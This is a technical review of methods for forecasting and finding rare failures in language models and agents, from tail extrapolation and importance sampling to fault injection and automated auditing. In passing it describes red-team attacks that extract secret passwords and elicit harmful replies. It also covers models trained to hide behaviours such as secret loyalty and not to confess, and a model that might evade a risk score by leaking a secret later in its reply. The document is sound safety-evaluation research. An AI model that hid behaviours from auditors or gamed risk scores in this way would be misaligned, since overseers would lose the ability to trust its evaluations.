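The range of 5 to 246 exaggerates the typical error because it uses each model's worst result. An evaluation set of 44 is also less than half the smallest that Jones and colleagues used, and the first word of a reply is a poor measure of harm. But larger evaluation sets did not reliably remove the error. In a separate analysis of the smallest Qwen3 model on a similar set of prompts, the average forecast of this kind of score was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. Forecasts from 5,000 prompts were also too high for several other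 scores, including reply length. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that these scores have a ceiling, and that the forecast line continues past it while the highest real scores only approach it.

Whether the forecast was too high or too low depended on the score, the prompts and the size of the evaluation set, so an evaluator can't assume that it errs on the safe side.

### Training models whose failures can be forecast

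Because the shape of the tail is a property of the model, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment. They use the evaluation set to forecast the highest scores in the simulated deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

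A model could become easier to forecast by becoming more likely to fail. In one run without a safeguard, the forecasts improved while the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore uses only the parts of each update that would lower a risk score.

The main language-model test was a password game in which the system prompt gave the model a secret password and told it never to reveal it, and the user tried to extract it. Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately built in an occupancy problem by making especially strong attacks only 0.32% of the prompts, so an evaluation set of 44 usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training a small Qwen3 model this way cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. A typical forecast had been off by a factor of almost 60, and after training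 it was off by less than a factor of two. Ordinary training to lower the risk scores and a statistical correction of the forecast each cut the squared error by less than a factor of 6.

The gain was less clear elsewhere. In a simulated grid where an agent had to avoid traps, the method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, but simply training the agent to earn more reward reduced it by a factor of 15. The first attempts on real toxic prompts improved the forecasts, but the models then answered most ordinary questions with asterisks, because the penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour applied at the wrong point in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count those runs as evidence. A gentler version, which limits how far the scores can move, left 79 of 80 ordinary replies normal. It reduced the squared error on real prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40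 held-out sets of prompts.

Training against a risk score can also make the score less reliable. A model penalised for opening its reply with the password might learn to reveal it a sentence later, which the score would miss. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a mid-sized model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none. That is encouraging, but the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and each language-model score covered only the first word or word fragment of a reply.

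A more basic limit is that the developer needs examples of the rare inputs for training. In one experiment, the evaluation sets contained only the mildest type of prompt, and the deployments contained the other types. This raised the original model's squared error from about 3 to 14. Training reduced the error by about the same factor as before, but it used samples of those other types, so the experiment does not show that the method would help with a condition nobody had foreseen.

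### Evidence from neighbouring forecasts

Other groups have tested related ideas more often than the Gumbel-tail method itself. Angell and colleagues estimated the elicitation probabilities of 7,725 reworded harmful requests, using importance sampling to reduce the computation needed. The estimates for a random 30% of the requests accurately predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70%. This supports the idea that scores from one sample of queries can be used to predict risk in another. But it is a weak test of long-range forecasting, because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first, the study did not extrapolate a line beyond the data, and rewordings of the same request appeared in both groups.

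In the same experiment, a harmless-looking rewording of one request raised the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would reply harmfully from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. An evaluator who tests only one wording of each request may badly misjudge how likely rare failures are.

Evaluators can also forecast success rates over repeated attempts at the same requests. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) modelled how the chance of success varies between requests. In their model, the share of requests that withstand every attempt shrinks by a constant factor for each tenfold increase in attempts. If 60% withstand 100 attempts and the factor is one half, 30% will withstand 1,000. According to their abstract, using 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 gave an average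 error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a naive baseline. They warn that the fit may change with a different set of requests.

Some models do not follow this pattern. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces the pattern to the number of requests that almost never succeed. When there are too few of these, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded falls much faster. A safety-trained version of Llama 3 had too few such requests and did not follow the pattern. This agrees with Schwarzer and Niekum's view that predictability depends on the model.

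Near misses can also be small mistakes that actually happened. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) borrows a law from seismology that relates the number of large earthquakes to the number of small ones. Wang used factual errors on easy questions to predict how many severe errors 21 models would make on hard questions. The predictions ranked the models only weakly (the correlation was 0.44, below the 0.75 target Wang had set in advance). They were too low for 17 models and too high for none. The proportion of small to large errors was similar on easy and hard questions, but models made more errors of every size on hard questions, and the size of that increase could not be predicted from the easy ones.

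The choice of prompts can affect an estimate even when it doesn't extrapolate far. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* found that its estimates of extreme behaviour varied substantially between artificial prompt distributions. The paper presents these estimates as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not to predict how often users will see the behaviour.

### An outage that leaves no near misses

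Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 sessions of the invented coding agent. Outages affect 1 session in 20,000, so about 95% of such tests contain no outage. The agent deletes data only during outages, so every session in those tests has an elicitation probability of zero, and the evaluator has no tail to extrapolate from.

A real agent might carry some tiny risk in ordinary sessions too. Suppose the one-in-100 session has a 1 in a trillion chance of a deletion, and the one-in-1,000 session a 1 in 100 billion chance. Extending the line to the month's 10 million sessions puts the worst session's chance at about 1 in 60 million. The scores are accurate for sessions in which the storage works, but about 500 sessions that month meet an outage, and each of those has a 1 in 100 chance of a deletion, nearly 600,000 times the forecast. The evaluator would expect fewer than one deletion in 10,000 months,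 but users would suffer five a month.

Resampling doesn't help, because running each session another thousand times while the storage is working shows how the agent's random choices vary but not what the agent does when the storage fails.

A larger test might help if outages affect sessions independently. The evaluator would then need about 60,000 sessions for a 95% chance of including at least one outage, and about 200,000 to expect ten outage sessions, which would supply all ten points for the line. But a real outage affects many sessions at once, so 200,000 sessions run in a single week could easily include no outages.

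If storage never fails in the test environment, no number of test sessions is enough to forecast failures that happen during storage outages. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical overall and still differ by any amount in their worst scores, once the deployment is large enough. In this example, the test differs from the real service in only 1 session in 20,000, but those sessions carry all of the risk that matters. An evaluator who suspects outages can stage them and fit a separate line to those sessions, but the ordinary scores give no reason to suspect them.

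## Sampling methods that make rare failures common

An evaluator who suspects that storage outages are dangerous need not wait for one. Suppose the evaluator of the invented coding agent runs 1,000 test sessions and stages an outage in half of them. The agent then deletes data in about 5 of the 500 outage sessions. The raw rate of 5 in 1,000 is far too high for real use, but the evaluator knows by how much. Outages are 10,000 times as common in the test (1 in 2) as in real use (1 in 20,000), so each deletion counts as one ten-thousandth of a deletion:

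(5 × 1/10,000) / 1,000 = 1/2,000,000

This is the agent's true failure rate. To expect five deletions in ordinary sessions, the evaluator would have to run 10 million.

Statisticians call this importance sampling. The evaluator draws runs from an altered version of the system that fails more often, known as the proposal, and weights each failure by how likely it was in the original system compared with the proposal:

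estimate = (1/N) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here N is the number of runs, h(xᵢ) is 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities of that run under the original system and the proposal. The estimate is correct on average if the proposal can produce every failure that the original can.

The evaluator still needs accurate weights. If outages actually affect 1 session in 5,000, the estimate above is four times too low. The staged outages must also resemble real ones.

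### Learning which inputs fail

In this example the evaluator already knew which sessions to oversample. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the failures themselves to work out which inputs to oversample. They turned the names and numbers in school maths problems into variables, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. The failures were heavily concentrated. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue.

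Kim and colleagues start by choosing all values equally often, then repeatedly shift towards the values that appear in failures. They use the final distribution as the proposal, but also draw some problems from the original distribution as a safeguard. If that share is 10%, for example, no weight can exceed 10, which limits the influence of a single unusual failure on the estimate.

On one problem, the sampling method needed 156 times fewer runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. The reduction was often much smaller, such as 4 to 16 times for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on another problem. The method needs only the model's answers, so evaluators can use it on models they can access only through an online service.

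"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or an error rate of 0.001%, but the error rates in these tests were mostly between 0.01% and 0.1%. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures for a reliable estimate. If a round of sampling contains no failures, the method has no data for updating the distribution, which stays the same. The method also searches only the variables the evaluator listed. For the coding agent, it could not reveal that outages matter unless "outage" were already one of the options.

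### Sampling replies from a less safe model

Evaluators can also apply importance sampling to a model's random choices. They keep the query fixed, draw replies from a less safe model and calculate how likely the original model would be to write each one. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or word fragments).

Angell and colleagues developed this approach because direct sampling took so much computation. Their test of repeated harmful requests used 10,000 replies per request. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B tied on the first try, but Qwen eventually gave a harmful reply to 63.9% of requests and Llama to 74.0%.

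Their procedure has four steps:

1. Build a family of less safe versions of the model by adjusting its internal activity. A setting controls the strength of the adjustment.
2. Keep these versions close to the original. The evaluator can mix the two models' probabilities for each token, which also keeps every reply that the original could write possible. The less safe version can also write only the opening and leave the rest to the original.
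3. Choose the settings. The evaluator tries random combinations on a tenth of the queries, weights the harmful replies, and picks the combination most likely to produce the harmful replies that the original model would write.
4. Sample replies from the chosen version, have an automatic judge mark the harmful ones, and apply the formula.

A stronger adjustment produces more harmful replies, but they may differ from those the original model would write. Suppose the original model writes harmful reply A with probability 0.00002 and harmful reply B with probability 0.00008, so the true rate of harmful replies is 1 in 10,000. The adjusted model writes A 40% of the time but B only once in 10,000 replies. In 1,000 samples, the evaluator sees about 400 copies of A, which together contribute 0.00002 to the estimate. About 90% of such tests contain no B, so they give estimates of about one-fifth of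 the true rate. A test with one B gives an estimate about eight times too high. The estimates average out to the true rate, although almost none of them is close to it.

With well-chosen settings, Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method also worked for flattering agreement with the user and invented facts, two faults that appear in reply to harmless queries. However, they tested each fault on only 20 queries, all leading questions.

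The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per query, which contain only one failure on average when the probability is 1 in 10,000. They excluded queries where direct sampling found no failures. No practical number of direct samples could confirm their estimate of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

The experiments tested single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering. The method also includes formulas for reasoning models and conversations, but a conversation also requires a model of how the user will respond.

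Changing the model does not help if the failure happens only under conditions that the test sessions lack. A reckless version of the coding agent might delete data in many ordinary sessions. But the real agent never deletes data while storage is working, so each of those deletions would have a weight of zero, and the estimate would be zero too.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Splitting, also called subset simulation, breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. If one run in ten reaches a first warning level, one in ten of those reaches a second, and one in ten of those fails, the failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The evaluator estimates each factor separately, starting each stage from the runs that reached the previous level.

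*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* applies this to runaway responses, which cost money and computing time. Its method, RareTrap, measures severity by the number of tokens a model generates. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the calculation went as follows:

| Stage | Prompts in the set | Threshold (tokens) | Share reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random | 878 | 10% |
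| 2 | Variations that still reach 878 | 1,719 | 10% |
| 3 | Variations that still reach 1,719 | 8,118 | 10% |
| 4 | Variations that still reach 8,118 | 20,000 | 33.5% |

At each stage, RareTrap sets the threshold so that a tenth of the prompts reach it, then makes small random changes to those prompts. It keeps a change only if the response still reaches the threshold. Multiplying the shares of prompts that reached the threshold at each of the four stages gives 0.000335, or about 1 in 3,000. The run used 3,700 prompts, and sampling that many directly would have produced only about one response that reached the final threshold.

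This probability applies to an artificial set of prompts, not to real use. RareTrap turns random numbers into strings of 40 tokens using a second, smaller model. Phi-4-reasoning exceeded 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts, a rate that clearly does not describe ordinary use. For one Nemotron model, the estimate was 54.5% when the model itself supplied the tokens and 0.93% when a small Qwen model did. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to Sonnet.

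RareTrap needs only a model's responses. In four comparisons with direct sampling, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval of the direct count. The paper does not claim the same accuracy for rates much lower than those in these comparisons.

Splitting also needs a measure of partial progress. This is easy when the outcome is response length, but harder when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether an agent deletes the data. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-made measure with one derived from a model's internal activity. Its estimates of how often attacks on a model succeed differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. However, the reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the true error could be considerably larger.

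### Splitting partial replies

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting while the model is still generating text. All the text comes from the original model, so the method needs no proposal distribution.

Suppose 100 replies are under way, each with a weight of 0.01, and 2 of them look dangerous. The evaluator starts 50 continuations from those 2 and 50 from the other 98. Each continuation in the first group now has a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004, and each in the second has a weight of 0.98/50, or 0.0196, so the weights still add up to 1. After several such rounds, the evaluator adds up the weights of the finished replies that contain the failure.

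The estimate is correct on average even if the evaluator misjudges what looks dangerous, but poor guidance makes estimates vary more from run to run. In one test, a small story-writing model continued the opening of a children's story, and a classifier flagged toxic results. About a million direct samples gave a rate of 1 in 80,000. When the classifier also scored the unfinished stories to guide the sampling, the average estimate was 50% too high and the method was less efficient than direct sampling. An unfinished story can be harmless and still turn toxic later. Liu and colleagues got better results by first grouping stories by the model's internal activity, then switching to the classifier.

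The best version's average estimate was within 1% of the direct count, but this is limited evidence of its accuracy. The average covers runs that used about half a million stories in total, individual runs varied by more than the estimate itself, and the direct count included only about 13 toxic stories. Liu and colleagues estimate that this version roughly doubled efficiency.

Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. In a test with another story, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the failure more than six times as common. Reusing the weighted ensemble samples gave new estimates that were 1% to 14% off. Two other methods, whose proposals were designed for the old definition, gave estimates about 60% too low because they had rarely produced the milder stories that now counted as failures.

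### Drawing a line between two models

Logit path extrapolation also uses a less safe model, but it doesn't reweight the results as importance sampling does. It blends the token probabilities of the two models in varying proportions, measures the failure rate where failures are common, and extends the trend to the original model. If the failure rate is 10% when the blend is 40% of the way to the original model, 1% at 60% and 0.1% at 80%, extending the trend gives an estimate of 0.01% for the original.

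On Qwen 3 4B, the method had to distinguish harmful requests that the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries from those that it never answered. This is easier than estimating each rate precisely. The method needed up to 30 times fewer replies than direct sampling, and it also did better than importance sampling.

This estimate can be wrong if the less safe model fails differently from the original. Suppose the original model destroys a file by deleting it once in a million runs and by overwriting it once in 50,000. If the less safe model almost always deletes, the blends will have a rising rate of deletions and hardly any overwriting. The line will then give an estimate of 1 in a million, when the true total is 21 in a million.

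In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) studied Qwen3-8B after training that made certain coding mistakes rarer, such as comparing secret tokens in a way that leaks information through timing. Their method, ALE, reverses the change that training made to the token probabilities and continues past the starting model until the mistakes become common. A scan that takes little compute, and doesn't require judging which outputs are failures, then selects one point along this path for measurement.

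At that point the evaluator labels 1,024 outputs. For each failure, the token probabilities show how quickly that output becomes rarer as the model moves back towards the trained version. Averaging this rate over the failures gives the slope of the line, so the evaluator does not need to measure other points. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of separate direct counts, at rates down to a few in 100,000.

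The same outputs can also be used for importance sampling, which allows a direct comparison with the line. Both methods worked for short expressions, where the mistake takes one form, but longer functions could fail in several ways. In one case, direct sampling found 21 failures, a rate of 1.2 in 10,000, and none of those faulty programs appeared among the amplified failures. The importance-sampling estimate was 1.3% of the true rate. Its 95% interval looked precise, running from 0.8% to 2% of the true rate, but even the upper end was 50 times too low. The line's estimate was only 31% too high.

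The line was not always better. In another case with poor coverage, its estimate was too low by a factor of eight, and in a case with good coverage it was too high by a factor of five. An evaluator can't tell whether coverage is good, because measuring it requires the direct count that these methods are meant to avoid. A large gap between the two estimates is still a warning that at least one of them is far off.

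### Rates near one in a billion

To validate an estimate of 1 in a billion, an evaluator needs a reliable reference value, and direct sampling would take about 100 billion runs to get within 10%. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoided this by choosing events whose probabilities they could calculate another way. Most were the appearance of a particular token somewhere in the output. The model assigns that token a probability at every step, so even outputs without the token contribute to the reference value.

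They make the proposal by training a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for departing from the original. They show why both parts are necessary by splitting the estimate's relative variance:

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is how often the proposal produces the event, and D measures how much the mix of events it produces differs from the original's. If D is zero and r is one half, 100 samples give a typical error of 10%, however rare the event is. But training that raises r can also raise D by concentrating the proposal on a few easy ways to produce the event.

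For single-token events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. On GPT-2 Small, estimates from 128 samples were usually within a factor of about 16 of the true probability for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. That margin is wide, but direct sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero from the same number of samples.

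GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma-2 model in these tests are tiny by current standards, and producing a particular token is much simpler than taking a dangerous action. The method also needs a training signal that points towards the failure before any failure has occurred. If that signal doesn't cover some kinds of failure, the weights on the samples may look stable even though the estimate leaves out most of the probability of failure.

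In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reached similar rates on models with one to four layers by splitting on internal activity. They estimated how often an input would make a given token the model's top output. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling over input text often found no such input and gave an estimate of zero. Their method usually had less bias than an older method that tended to overestimate, but the older method scored better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily than overestimates. An evaluator deciding whether a release is safe might reasonably prefer the older method.

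### How closely the samples match real failures

A proposal gives accurate estimates only if its failures resemble those of the original model. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *PosteriorBench*. They collected 50 million replies from Qwen3.5-0.8B to each of 20 real user prompts, a billion in total, and used text patterns to label seven behaviours, including profanity and Chinese characters. From these they made 21 tasks, each with genuine examples for comparison, in which the behaviour occurs at rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

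Each method had to build a sampler that produced the behaviour in at least 10% of replies. Xun and colleagues then measured whether the sampler covered the genuine examples, whether its own examples were realistic, and how many model runs were needed to build it.

None of the tested methods was both efficient and faithful to the genuine distribution. Instructing the model to show the behaviour, or adjusting its internal activity as Angell and colleagues do, took few resources but stopped improving after about 100,000 runs, still far from that distribution. Training on genuine examples kept improving and caught up after about a million runs. But when the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 replies, finding each genuine example takes about 100,000 replies, and these methods are supposed to avoid that much sampling. More elaborate training methods from earlier research generally did no better.

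In one task, the model had to explain a phrase, and the behaviour being tested for was profanity. A sampler based on a well-chosen instruction gave typical genuine examples a probability tens of billions of times too low. Over 50 tokens, this is a factor of about 1.65 per token. Such small mismatches multiply as a reply gets longer, which is a serious problem for agents whose sessions run to many thousands of tokens. All the methods did worse when Xun and colleagues allowed replies of up to 2,048 tokens and used a language model to identify two more complex behaviours.

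Xun and colleagues found that blending a sampler with the original model, as Angell and colleagues recommend, improved every method they tried it on. The methods that use little compute also remained far from the genuine distribution in four tasks on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. The benchmark did not include weighted ensemble sampling, ALE or iterative unalignment, so their faithfulness on these tasks is unknown. A sampler that doesn't match the whole distribution can still be useful, for example by giving developers a few realistic failures to study. However, the samplers closer to the genuine distribution estimated rates more accurately.

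| Method | Access needed | Held fixed | Lowest rate validated | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned input sampling (Five-Nines) | Answers only | List of variables and their values | About 1 in 10,000 | Finds no failures to learn from |
| Importance sampling with a less safe model | Model weights | Query | About 1 in 10,000 | Proposal rarely produces some forms of failure |
| RareTrap | Responses only | Constructed prompt distribution | Only rates that direct sampling could also measure | No graded measure of severity |
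| Weighted ensemble | Model weights for the best version | Query | About 1 in 80,000 | Early text gives little sign of the failure |
| Logit path extrapolation | Token probabilities of two models | Query | About 1 in 100,000, for sorting requests only | Trend bends, or the second model fails differently |
| ALE | Token probabilities before and after training | Query | A few in 100,000 | Trend bends between the measured point and the target |
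| Iterative unalignment | Model weights and further training | Query | About 1 in a billion, for token events on small models | Training signal overlooks some forms of failure |
| Splitting on internal activity | Model weights | Input distribution | About 1 in a billion, for single tokens on tiny models | Statistical model of the internal activity is inaccurate |

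## Finding and recreating the conditions that cause failure

A system's overall failure rate combines its failure rates under different conditions. For each condition, the evaluator multiplies how often it occurs by how often the system fails in it, then adds up the results:

failure rate = Σ P(condition) × P(failure given the condition)

The invented coding agent fails only during storage outages, when it deletes data in 1 of every 100 sessions, so ordinary sessions add nothing to this sum.

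An evaluator who simulates an outage in each session needs only 299 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing a deletion, instead of 6 million ordinary ones. The chance of seeing no deletions in those 299 sessions is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. This works only if someone thinks of outages and can recreate them. The simulation also can't show how often outages happen, so the evaluator has to learn that from another source, such as the storage provider's incident records.

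Sometimes the test data already include the dangerous condition, but the average result hides it. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) splits the results of an object detector for use in cars by weather and time of day. The detector found 65% of the people in the test images overall, but only 5 of the 22 who appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. If those detections were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate in those conditions runs from about 8% to 45%, so 22 people are enough to show that the detector does worse there, but too few to estimate precisely how much worse.

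Splitting the data more finely leaves less in each group. The foggy-night images contained a single truck, which the detector missed. Wrong labels also distort the estimates for small groups more. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved some clear-day results into the fog group, the group's estimate rose visibly because there were few real fog results to dilute them.

### Listing hazards

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers systems that can be dangerous even when no part has broken. It sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are safe. Engineers worry most about the "unknown unsafe" scenarios. Once they find one, they can test it and fix the problem, but nobody can count how many remain.

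Hazard analysis finds such scenarios on paper. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts list the losses they want to prevent, map which parts of the system control which others, and examine every control action. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) checks whether each action could cause a hazard in any of four ways, and finds several unsafe possibilities for each. The table applies the four checks to the coding agent's power to delete files.

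| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't take it | Temporary files fill the disk |
| The agent takes it and causes harm | The agent deletes the only copy of a file |
| Wrong time or order | The agent deletes the original before the new copy is safe |
| Wrong duration | The agent keeps deleting after the clean-up is finished |

The third row should prompt an analyst to look for conditions in which the agent might wrongly believe that a copy is safe, such as a storage outage.

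Language models can draft these lists. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a model wrote 50 unsafe actions and 50 scenarios leading to them for a braking controller. Human reviewers judged 39 of the actions and 49 of the scenarios correct and useful. These counts don't show how many hazards the model left out, which matters more for finding hidden worst cases. The example also came from a published STPA handbook, which the model may have seen in training.

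### Combinations of conditions

Testing conditions one at a time can miss a failure that needs two of them at once. Ten conditions that are each either present or absent make 1,024 combinations, and running each one 299 times would take over 300,000 sessions. But six well-chosen combinations cover all four present-or-absent settings of every pair of conditions. Running those six 299 times each takes about 1,800 sessions and gives at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure that a pair of conditions causes in 1% of sessions. These tests may still miss a failure that needs three conditions.

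The evaluator also needs to know how often each combination of conditions occurs. Suppose outages affect 1 session in 20,000 and server overload affects 1 in 1,000. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 1 session in 20 million. But if outages cause overload, because thousands of programs keep retrying their requests, the two could coincide in 1 session in 20,000, a thousand times as often.

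Testing every combination is practical when there are few factors, and helps separate their effects. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tested every combination of three agent software stacks, two sizes of the gpt-oss model, three fault conditions, 25 tasks and three random seeds, for a total of 1,350 runs. When tools malfunctioned, the larger model did not keep a larger share of its normal score than the smaller one. The results suggested that error handling in the surrounding software mattered more than model size, although two models are too few to settle this.

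### Fault injection

Fault injection means deliberately breaking something that the system depends on. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, do this for agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. The developer supplies the agent, its tools and a task, and AgentCheck then:

1. Runs the agent normally and records every tool response.
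2. Runs it again with a fault in a response. There are 12 types of fault, including timeouts and out-of-date values.
3. Replays the recorded responses while the agent makes the same calls as before, and switches to the live tools once it does something different.
4. Repeats the run with the identical fault after the developer turns on a possible fix.

The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. When the agents failed, they usually carried on confidently with wrong data and rarely crashed, so an evaluator who looked only for error messages would miss most of these failures.

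Tests like these contain far more faults than real use does, so their pass rates do not predict reliability in real use. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sets the chance of a fault at each tool step to values from 0 to 50%. At 10%, a task with ten such steps has a 65% chance of at least one fault.

An explicit error message doesn't always help. In *Hell or High Water* (2025), agents received a message that a function was unavailable and that they should try another. Accuracy still dropped sharply, even for Gemini 2.0, the best model tested. Larger open-weight models did far better than smaller ones, which seems to conflict with the gpt-oss result. This may be because the two results use different measures, since a larger model can score higher with broken tools and still lose the same share of its normal score. All these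 models are well behind current ones.

A simulated fault may also differ from the real one in the detail that triggers the failure. Suppose the coding agent deletes data because, during a real outage, the storage service wrongly reports that a folder is empty. An evaluator who simulates the outage with error messages could run 299 sessions, or 299,000, without seeing a deletion. Incident records can show what the service returned. Without them, the evaluator should try several versions of the outage: an error, a long silence, a false report that a folder is empty, and a false report that a file has been saved.

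Once a test produces a failure, the evaluator has to work out which condition caused it. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes each failure by the wrong action, the point in the task where it happened, the condition that triggered it and what the agent should have done. It then writes a new task with the same trigger in a different setting and checks whether the failure recurs. If a coding agent deleted photos after a storage service falsely reported that their folder was empty, the new task might involve accounting records and the same false report. A second deletion would suggest that the false report was the cause.

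### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, an algorithm chooses the disturbances and learns from each run which ones bring the system closer to failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots of possible collisions. The method needs a simulator and an estimate of how likely each disturbance is. The algorithm's total reward for a run is

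log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ + R if the run ends in failure

log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ − d if it does not

Here the p's are the probabilities of the n disturbances, R is a bonus, and d measures how far the run was from failure. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failing run gets the highest reward. Suppose the coding agent deletes data after a timeout (1 in 1,000) followed by a false report of an empty folder (1 in 10), and also after five unrelated faults (1 in 100 each). The first sequence has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the second 1 in 10 billion. The algorithm would favour the first, which users are far more likely to meet.

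Lee and colleagues searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found near collisions in 18. The encounters started from positions likely to lead to trouble, and the algorithm then looked for the worst outcome, so ACAS X wouldn't necessarily fail 18% of the time in ordinary use. In several cases the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond to a warning. Other cases were less realistic, such as those in which pilots first manoeuvred against the warning and then obeyed it.

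Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, applied the idea to language models driving a simulated car. They froze the simulation and changed the prompt by hiding sensor readings, adding noise, reordering details, removing worked examples or asking for a different driving style. These changes could be combined in 240 ways. They sampled five decisions for each combination they tested, and in one version they rewarded the search algorithm more when those decisions disagreed more.

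In a search of about a quarter of the 240 combinations, 45% were unstable, meaning that the five decisions included more than two different actions. Searching all 240 gave the same share. The partial search was therefore a way to estimate how unstable a model is with fewer tests, but the result doesn't show that the algorithm finds failures better than random sampling, which would have given the same share on average. The reward also treated the loss of any sensor as equally likely, though Chakraborty and colleagues explain how to change this.

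*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained one model to continue ordinary conversations in ways that led another to write unsafe text, and rewarded it for both causing harm and using likely wording. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this method succeeded about five times as often as earlier methods, with wording about twice as likely. However, the likelihoods were calculated using the model under test, so they may not match what users write.

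Like splitting, adaptive stress testing works best with a measure of partial progress towards failure, in this case the distance d between two aircraft. Most unwanted behaviour by language models has no obvious equivalent because, as Xun and colleagues point out, it either happens or doesn't.

### Automated auditors and planted faults

An automated auditor is an agent that plans and runs its own tests. *Agent-Testing Agent* (2025) describes one that asks the user what the system is for, reads the system's code and researches the field. It then lists likely weaknesses in order of priority and tests for them. Reading the coding agent's software might reveal that it treats a failed storage request as an empty folder, which an auditor would be unlikely to learn from conversation alone.

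Auditors usually find more failures when they adapt their tests to earlier results than when they use a fixed set. *CART* (2026) compared the two approaches on several models, and adaptive testing usually produced both a higher failure rate and more serious failures. The number of adaptive tests that target a problem does not measure how common that problem is in real use. Most of the adaptive tests targeted two kinds of error that kept yielding new variants, but the highest failure rate was for a less-tested problem, models exposing their own identity.

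An auditor can't tell what share of a real system's faults it has found, because nobody knows how many there are. Blind exercises avoid this problem by planting known faults for the auditor to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess when asked directly. They also built an investigator agent that could use different sets of auditing tools. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation.

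Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations. Training the models more effectively not to confess also made auditing harder. A detection rate measured on one type of planted fault may therefore not apply to another, let alone to a fault that nobody intended.

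*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which tries to bring out hidden behaviour without finding its trigger. The auditor retrains a limited number of the model's parameters on a small, fixed set of prompts and replies, which don't have to closely resemble the hidden behaviour. This exposed hidden behaviours in controlled settings, but the paper doesn't compare the method with other auditing methods. The method may not help with the coding agent, whose fault could be poor judgement about an unusual storage response rather than a behaviour that training had hidden.

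### Comparing a system with its predecessor

After an update, an evaluator can focus on failures that the old system didn't have. Lee and colleagues developed a version of adaptive stress testing that runs the new and old systems in parallel from the same random seed. The search algorithm receives a bonus if the new system fails and loses the same amount if the old one fails too. This directs the search towards new faults but misses those that both versions share. For example, if both the old and new versions of a coding agent deleted data during outages, the bonus and penalty would cancel out.

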